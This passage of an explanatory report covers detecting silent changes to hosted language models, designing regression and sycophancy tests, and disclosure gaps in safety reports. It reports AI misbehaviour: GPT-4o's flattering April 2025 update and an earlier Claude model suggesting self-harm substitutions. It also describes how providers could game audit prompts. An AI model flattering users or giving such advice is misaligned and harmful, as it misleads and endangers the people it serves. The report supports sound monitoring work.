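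Even with these limits, the result is some of the best public evidence about OpenAI's 2023 promise not to make changes that affect the outputs of pinned models. One of the endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no detected change between June and December 2025. Tschisgale and Wulff's physics tests of the same snapshot, which used a very different method, also found no trend.

### Confirming a change and finding its cause

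Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, or how many real ones the study missed. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A provider that cooperates can confirm a detected change. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the model's weights may have stayed the same.

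None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. A new system prompt, a quantised model and a different processor can all shift the distribution of answers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate a substituted model from other changes to the service. The details of a change sometimes hint at its cause. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the provider had altered only how it converted tokens into text.

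The problem is worse when a tester compares an endpoint with a reference copy rather than with the endpoint's own earlier outputs. An honest provider may run the right model with different settings from the tester's. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a test with a single reference treats such legitimate choices as evidence of substitution. Gao and colleagues partly avoided this by accepting two levels of precision, but an endpoint that failed their test could still have been running Meta's weights with, for example, a different sampling method. Any change may matter to a user whose program has stopped working, but a low p-value alone is not enough evidence to accuse a provider of secretly replacing a model.

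### Shrinking access

The cheapest and most sensitive tests depend on logprobs, which few endpoints return and providers can withdraw. Access has become rarer among the leading closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Claude models have never returned logprobs and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT flagships Hsiao tested, up to GPT-5.4, still returned them, but GPT-6 Astra does not.

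B3IT doesn't need logprobs, but it does need a low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API. According to OpenRouter (2026), Claude models since Opus 4.7 don't support the temperature setting, and OpenRouter ignores it if a user sends it. A tester who asked for a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter would get answers at the default temperature without an error message, and many ordinary prompts would look like ties. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the setting, and *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that many other recent models don't support it.

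Providers can also restrict requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This blocked one-token requests and made the test more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues don't suggest that OpenAI did this to prevent monitoring. A dishonest provider could recognise repeated "x" prompts and always send them to the original model. Testers can make this harder by varying the prompts, but that costs more.

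Tests of the newest closed models mostly have to compare ordinary text generated at the default temperature. These tests cost more or detect fewer changes than logprob tracking, but a provider can't block them without also restricting ordinary use.

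## How a user can test whether a change matters

A two-sample test can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they are worse, which depends on how the model is used. An update that shortens answers might suit a customer service bot but harm a tutoring program built on the same model. To see how a change affects their own work, users need a regression set, which is a fixed set of prompts with scoring rules. They rerun the prompts after each change and score the answers to see what got worse.

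### Building a regression set

The most useful prompts come from real use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers a product's core workflows and the failures its developers have already seen. The developers rerun this set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents that the model can search change. They check the new answers for broken rules, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private information, but the wording can differ from the old answers.

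Each prompt needs a scoring rule, and a careless rule can make a model seem worse when it isn't. The 2023 study of GPT-4, for example, counted working programs as failures because of the formatting marks around them. Users should store the full answers as well as the scores, so that they can apply a better rule later. They should also record the date, the model's identifier, the settings and their own prompt. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) argues that developers have to track versions of both the model and the prompt.

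Users have to record a baseline before they suspect a change. A ChatGPT user who began testing GPT-4o on 26 April 2025 would have had no baseline, because OpenAI had already replaced the earlier version.

One answer per prompt is rarely enough to show whether a change matters. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two small open-weight models, Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The newer model scored only 1.6 points higher, but by Cacioli's measure it was reliably better on about a tenth of the questions and reliably worse on another tenth. A single run at a temperature of 0 missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

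Cacioli set a low threshold, counting a shift of two correct answers in ten as reliable. When a model gets a question right half the time, chance alone produces a shift at least that large about half the time. But 71% of the shifts were at least four answers in ten, which chance produces much less often.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeating each question reduces the variance of the average score when questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Repetition cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few answers per question, adding new questions is usually better.

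The settings should stay the same and match those of the real product. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers because doing so changes the behaviour under test. A lower temperature can also hide a real change if the model's preferred answer stays the same.

### A worked test for sycophancy

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim that the model would have answered the same content differently if the user had taken a different stance. A test should therefore keep the content the same and vary only the user's connection to it. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding "I wrote" or "I did not write" to requests for feedback. One part of the public benchmark Syco-bench credits the same idea either to the user or to someone else.

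To test whether an update has made a model more flattering about business plans, a user could write 200 short plans, each with a serious flaw, such as a café that sells coffee for less than it costs to make. They submit each plan in two new conversations, once as their own and once as a stranger's. Both prompts ask whether the author should invest their savings in the plan, and tell the model to begin with yes or no. The rest of the wording has to stay the same. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy.

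With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| Verdict on the user's plan | Verdict on the stranger's plan | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 20 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 16 |
| No | No | 170 | 140 |

The main result is that verdicts favourable only for the user rose from 10% to 20% of the plans. Some of these will occur by chance. A model whose verdicts didn't depend on authorship, and which approved each copy at random with 10% probability, would approve only the user's copy in 9% of pairs (0.1 × 0.9) and only the stranger's copy equally often. Subtracting the second row from the first removes this effect on average, leaving 16 pairs for the old version and 36 for the new one.

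The pairs with two favourable verdicts also matter, because all the plans are bad. A model that praises everything, as GPT-4o tended to in April 2025, would produce these pairs and not those in the first row. Adding some sound plans would also let the user detect a model that rejects everything.

### How many trials the test needs

The standard formula for comparing two independent proportions gives the number of trials for each version:

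n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

Here p_1 and p_2 are the rates before and after the change. A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power uses z values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% therefore takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 197 trials.

| Rate before | Rate after | Trials per version |
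|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

Other approximations give slightly different answers. The one in *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning medical studies, gives 199 trials for each version to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Each trial in the business plan test takes two conversations, so comparing two versions would take almost 800 conversations, which is cheap through an API. Rare failures are much harder to measure. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take more than 9,000 conversations.

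The formula assumes the trials are independent. Twenty plans tested ten times each give 200 results, but they mainly show how the model treats those 20 plans. In Miller's example of a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the real standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

Testing both versions on the same plans helps because some plans are more tempting to praise than others, and this difference then cancels out. For such paired data, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which considers only the items whose result changed. Suppose the count rose from 20 plans to 40 because 30 plans were added and 10 dropped out. If the versions were equally sycophantic, these 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only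 about 0.2% of the time. Common sample-size calculators, like the formula above, assume unpaired data, so they usually overstate how many plans a paired test needs.

### When the scoring model changes

A program can count yes and no answers, but a person or another language model has to judge whether a page of feedback is too flattering. If that model is also hosted, its provider can change it, and if the change makes it a more lenient grader, the product will seem to have improved.

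*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine learning proposals. One newer version, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments about each. Its average score had also changed, but someone checking only the average would have missed that the model had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

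If the new grader is uniformly harsher or more lenient, a user can adjust the scores. If it ranks the answers differently, the user has to score everything again, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the user shouldn't rely on it. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples can distinguish these cases. They settled the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule's diagnoses also fit two later pairs of models.

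*Who Drifted* uses a similar set of examples scored by people. The examples never change, so an update to the product can't affect how the grader scores them. If the grader's scores move away from the human ones, the grader must have changed. When the study replaced one Gemini grader with another, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs.

A simpler protection is to mix the stored answers with new ones, remove the labels and have one version of the grader score them all on the same day. Any earlier change in the grader then affects both sets equally. The grader could still be a poor judge of flattery, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes a concern that researchers typically don't check such graders against human perception. Scoring a sample by hand would expose the grader's worst disagreements with a human reader.

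### Why a good result can mislead

A regression set can only find failures that its prompts provoke. Syco-bench tests whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, plays along with delusions, and judges an idea differently depending on who is credited with it. Models' scores on these four tests are only weakly related, so a model that is honest about business plans could still encourage someone who believes they are a prophet.

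*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a paper about managing deployed systems, recommends testing each update on a fresh set of prompts as well as the permanent one. The permanent set lets the user compare results over time, and the fresh set can cover new uses. But a fresh set has no stored baseline, so the user can compare versions on it only while the older version is still available.

Tests run without memory can also miss sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without a memory profile based on those conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. A developer whose product has memory should test the product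 both without a profile and with the same invented profile each time. In a consumer app, memories saved between two tests can change the answers, and a user could mistake this for a model update.

Single-message tests also miss failures that develop under pressure. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, 6.99% of answers were sycophantic in conversations with several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. GPT-OSS-120B, however, did slightly better in the longer conversations.

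A tester can include longer conversations in a regression set by sending the same objections in the same order each time. This script is easy to repeat, but the objections may not fit what the model has just written. A simulated user can respond more naturally, but it is another model, and the tester has to keep the same version of it across tests. *FIGS* uses a fixed open-weight model, which plays the user for five messages and adapts to each reply.

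Measuring many things at once makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this across every comparison, including those a user might be tempted to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 measures, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 20, the next below 0.05 / 19 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that fails. Choosing one main measure before the test avoids much of this problem.

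### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

For each request x, g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 12 of 200 requests in a regression set have a different type of outcome after an update, D is 6%. Nobody has to decide which outcome was better to calculate D, and the user gets a list of 12 cases to read. The paper proposes the statistic but doesn't test it.

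D does not detect a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. If GPT-4o criticised a business plan in March and called it brilliant in April, D would be zero because the model answered both times. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately. To test for sycophancy, the user could also count favourable and unfavourable verdicts as separate outcomes.

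D also counts fixed and broken tasks alike. If an update fixes 15 tasks out of 200 and breaks another 15, D is 15% but the total score doesn't change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied tasks that an update breaks, called negative flips. In each of five updates to small open-weight models, the old version had solved between 43 and 125 problems from a programming benchmark, and the new version failed between 10 and 17 of those.

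An unchanged model will usually have a D above zero because its answers vary from run to run. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, changed 14.4% of its answers to Huang's moral questions between two occasions. The user should first run the set twice on the same version and use the resulting D as the baseline.

### Deciding whether to adopt an update

A company that builds a product on a hosted model can turn these measurements into rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes three controls. A production contract defines the model's required behaviour in measurable terms. A test suite groups prompts by risk and scores each group separately, so good results in one can't hide failures in another. A compatibility gate blocks the update and starts a review if any group misses its threshold.

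Their example is an assistant that writes code for backend systems.

| Risk | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty database code | Run the code against test cases | More than 95% pass, including some mandatory tests |
| Broken JSON, a format that other programs read | Check the format | 100% comply |
| Insecure code | Run standard security tests | No violations |

Absolute thresholds are hard to use. A model that produces valid JSON 99.5% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing 200 tests without an error, so a gate that allows no errors would usually reject it. Also, 200 answers with no security violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge they chose their thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem.

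In their small trial, they wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand on seven Claude models in the web interface. Results for authentication and database code were stable, but structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. These examples support testing each risk separately, but they mostly show differences between models with different names rather than drift in a model that kept the same name.

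In one result that did concern a single model name, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and a model that passes a test 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row in about a third of cases.

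A test gate can block an update only if the company controls when its product switches model versions. If the product calls an alias, the provider may change the model before the company has tested the new version. A failed test can then only prompt a repair or a move to another model.

### What pinning buys

A company that pins a dated snapshot can control when it switches versions. It can run the old and new versions on the same prompts with the same grader, fix whatever broke, and then switch. It can still collect a baseline if it forgot to do so earlier.

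This protection lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* notes that scheduled retirements effectively force developers to adopt newer versions. A developer should run the regression set on the replacement as soon as it is available, to leave time for rewriting prompts, and should save a large set of answers from the old model before it is retired.

Even when a snapshot is pinned, the systems around the weights can change, as Anthropic's routing fault showed, so developers should still rerun a small part of their regression set regularly. Pinning can also preserve a model's weaknesses. A company that stayed on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 avoided the June version's formatting changes but kept a model that was much easier to jailbreak.

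### Testing ChatGPT without an API

ChatGPT users can't pin a version, but they can run a smaller form of the same test. They can save a set of prompts and, every few weeks, paste each one into a new conversation with memory and custom instructions turned off. They should use the same model and thinking time in every round, and save each answer with the date and the model name shown on screen. If the answers seem different, OpenAI's release notes may show whether the company announced a change.

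A test by hand can detect only large effects. According to the table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes 21 trials per version, or 42 conversations in the business plan test. That might have been enough to detect the April 2025 update, which gave extravagant praise, but the March version was also sycophantic, so the rise may have been too small to detect.

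For a single important decision, a user can skip the statistics and ask about the plan twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's. If only the first verdict is favourable, they have good reason to distrust it. Two favourable verdicts are more reassuring, but they could come from a model that praises everything, so the user can also submit an obviously bad plan to check.

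## What version names and safety reports let outsiders check

Most people who want to know how a model behaves will never test it themselves, so they rely on published results, especially the safety reports, called system cards or model cards, that companies release with their models. These results are useful only if they describe the system people are using. Regulators have the same problem. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a model's compliance once and assume that the API will keep serving the same model.

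Abraham and Bucknall call the missing record a chain of custody, a term from criminal law for the record showing that evidence in court is what the police collected. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much of this record AI companies make public.

### What the scorecard found

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. It covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. A separate set of four questions covers seven hosting companies.

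One rater scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence in more than 270 entries. Where every company scored zero, the rater searched for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies from scratch, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
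|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documented names that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries about safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
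| A way to match an API answer to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Fewer than half of the companies Abraham and Bucknall assessed document changes in the behaviour of existing models. They give the number as four in the text but three in the coded score beside it.

These counts are more informative than the total scores. OpenAI scored the most points, 23 out of 37 (62.2%). Cohere had the highest percentage, 62.9%, with 22 points out of 35, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Scoring one answer differently could reverse that order. Meta came last with 8 points, partly because its API had a waiting list during some of the study. The totals also include points for things like long retirement notices, which don't help anyone trace a safety result to a model.

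Most of the companies publish serious safety tests but leave out the information that would connect the results to a particular version.

### The GPT-5 example

OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on 7 August 2025, with results for two main models labelled gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot it tested. An auditor who sends prompts to the dated snapshot therefore can't confirm that the published scores apply to it.

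A reader can make a good guess about which API snapshot matches gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 system card that the API gives direct access to the thinking model, and the snapshot has the same date as the card. The card contains no such clue for gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT.

In its October addendum, OpenAI compares a version of that model from 15 August with one from 3 October. The first date suggests that OpenAI had already replaced the version described in the card after eight days.

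| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers on emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Hallucination rate on short factual questions | 49% | 52% |

The first two tests use deliberately difficult prompts. Even so, someone who read the August card in November would have seen results for a model that had since become much safer for people in distress and possibly a little less reliable on facts. The first two tests didn't exist when the August version came out, but OpenAI could run them on that version later because it still had the weights, which an outsider would not have.

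OpenAI's comparisons with older models are also hard to trace. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that scores for models already in service come from their "latest versions" and may differ from those published at launch. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card have the same note. These notes show that a model's scores can change while its name stays the same, but they don't identify the versions compared.

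OpenAI did not run separate safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation. It relied on the gpt-5-thinking results instead.

### How far Anthropic's names go

Anthropic gets partial credit for naming the snapshot it tested. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, each undated name, such as claude-opus-5, refers to one fixed snapshot, even though the missing date makes it look like an alias. New weights get a new name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that its results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. A reader can therefore use the model name in an API request to find the matching results.

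This makes the scorecard's zero for matching answers to evaluations look somewhat harsh. Abraham and Bucknall's definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to connect an API response to the right evaluation, and Anthropic's documents arguably allow that. But when they explain the zero, they ask for a way to verify that the served system is identical to the tested one, which no company offers. Outsiders who rely on matching names must trust the company to be honest and competent, but matching names would still be a large improvement on the GPT-5 card, and OpenAI could provide them by adding one line.

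Anthropic's version names also have limits. For Opus 4.7, some scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but the scores don't describe the model customers use.

The names also identify only part of the system. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID and weights stay the same. It says such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts behaving differently.

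A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. According to *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, that earlier model often suggested replacing one method of self-harm with a supposedly safer one. Anthropic saw these failures mainly on the API without a system prompt, and reduced them on claude.ai by strengthening its prompt. A developer who builds on the API needs the API results, even though the model has the same name in both places.

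OpenAI ran its main content-safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. This isolates the model's own behaviour, but the scores don't measure the complete service.

### Dated logs and alias histories

A useful change log would cover every layer that can affect an answer. Each entry would give the date, the layer, the model names affected and any tests the company repeated. OpenAI's note of 22 January 2026 about GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt comes close, since it gives the date, the model and the intended change in tone. The entries for the alias chat-latest are less helpful. OpenAI logged updates on 6 August and 7 October 2026, but both entries describe the new snapshot only as the latest model available in ChatGPT.

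Safety reports need their own change logs because companies correct them after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised the health scores in GPT-6 Astra's system card after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. Anyone who had quoted the card before then would have had the wrong figures. In the log for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) notes that some concerns in the card apply to a previous version of the safeguards.

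An alias history would list every snapshot an alias has pointed to, with dates, not just the current one. A researcher who tested deepseek-chat in 2024 can still use DeepSeek's log to work out which model answered.

Customers of hosting companies need the same information from the host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku available for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a low-precision format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose its precision for the same model. Together was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information, which shows that a host can do so.

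### What a content hash proves

Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each deployment by a content hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Customers can request an old deployment by its hash, so a tester who records the hash can test the same deployment again later.

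A customer who can only use the API sees a hash that Replicate supplies, and has to trust that the file with that hash produced the answer. Abraham and Bucknall's claim that the hash lets an evaluator verify that the served system is bit-identical to the tested one is therefore too strong for such a customer. But if a company printed the hash of its weights in a safety report, an inspector with access to its servers could later compute the hash of the file there and compare the two, without the company publishing the weights.

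A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the router or the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two models as the same except for classifiers added to Fable, so their weights would have the same hash. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 wouldn't have changed a hash of the weights either.

Companies could publish a separate hash for each layer, which would show that a system prompt had changed without revealing its wording. Someone might guess a short prompt and check the guess against the published hash, but adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this. Hashes can't show whether a change matters, because saving identical weights in a different file format changes the hash without changing any answer.

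A server could return a cryptographic proof of inference, which shows that an answer came from running weights with a published hash on a given prompt. The customer could check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so it is impractical to do for every request to a large model.

Proving a random sample of answers would take less computation than proving them all. Suppose a company secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, and had to prove which model produced one answer in every 1,000, chosen at random after it had replied. Among a million requests, about ten of the selected answers would come from the wrong model. The chance of selecting none is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. But the proof would cover only the parts of the system that the company included in the calculation.

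### When a change should trigger disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document and monitor general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall object that the rules rely on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without defining them clearly. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation, so it cannot reach that threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

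Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

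The proposal does not specify how large a shift should count, and its effect depends heavily on that choice. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have set off the drift trigger, because its answers were noticeably different. It would have set off the capability trigger only if the tests had included sycophancy, which OpenAI's did not. So under these rules OpenAI might have had to update its documentation, but could still have released the model.

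The component trigger would have covered OpenAI's unannounced cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026. But a company can log only the changes it knows about. Part of OpenAI's cut was a mistake, and Anthropic took weeks to find its routing fault.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders could check some of these disclosures with their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products. These six include the four companies with the highest transparency scores. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

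Abraham and Bucknall argue that such terms weaken the case for relying on published documents, because a company can release a detailed safety report while keeping the right to stop others from testing the model. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. Press reports named benchmarking among the concerns.

That case involved a direct competitor, so it is weak evidence that companies use these clauses against academics. Researchers have published many tests of models from all six companies. Some may have avoided a project for fear of losing access, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

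Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. They should notify the provider after the test, because a provider that knew the tester's account could treat its requests differently.

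### The case against stricter rules

Companies sometimes need to change a model quickly to make it safer, as OpenAI did when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI moved the rules about when the model must ask for confirmation before using a computer into the system message, partly so that it could update them rapidly. Requiring companies to log such changes afterwards wouldn't delay them, but requiring them to repeat every safety evaluation first could. The large improvement in GPT-5 Instant's answers to people in distress might well have triggered that second requirement. A workable rule would let urgent fixes go live before the full evaluation is complete.

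Security is a good reason to withhold some details. For this reason, OpenAI's public account of the safeguards for dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, omits information that attackers might find useful. A log that described each new filter could help people get round it. An entry that gave only the date and the layer would reveal much less, although an attacker might still use it to confirm that a filter had changed.

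Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to refuse some kinds of access than others. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used logprobs to recover proprietary details of a model, including the size of its internal representations. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold logprobs, even though they make outside monitoring much cheaper. Publishing dates, version names and properly constructed hashes doesn't carry the same risk.

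Stricter rules would increase companies' costs and expose them to more audits, and Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks. Logging every small change could make the important ones hard to find, so a log would need to let readers filter entries by model and layer.

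Companies could also game any fixed threshold. If they know which prompts a regulator uses, they can keep the answers to those prompts stable while the model's other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to secret tests, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

A company could also avoid a threshold by splitting one large change into several small ones. If the threshold is a five-point change in a safety score, ten updates that each lower the score by one point would never reach it when each is compared only with the previous version. The fifth update would reach the threshold if each were compared with the last fully evaluated version instead.
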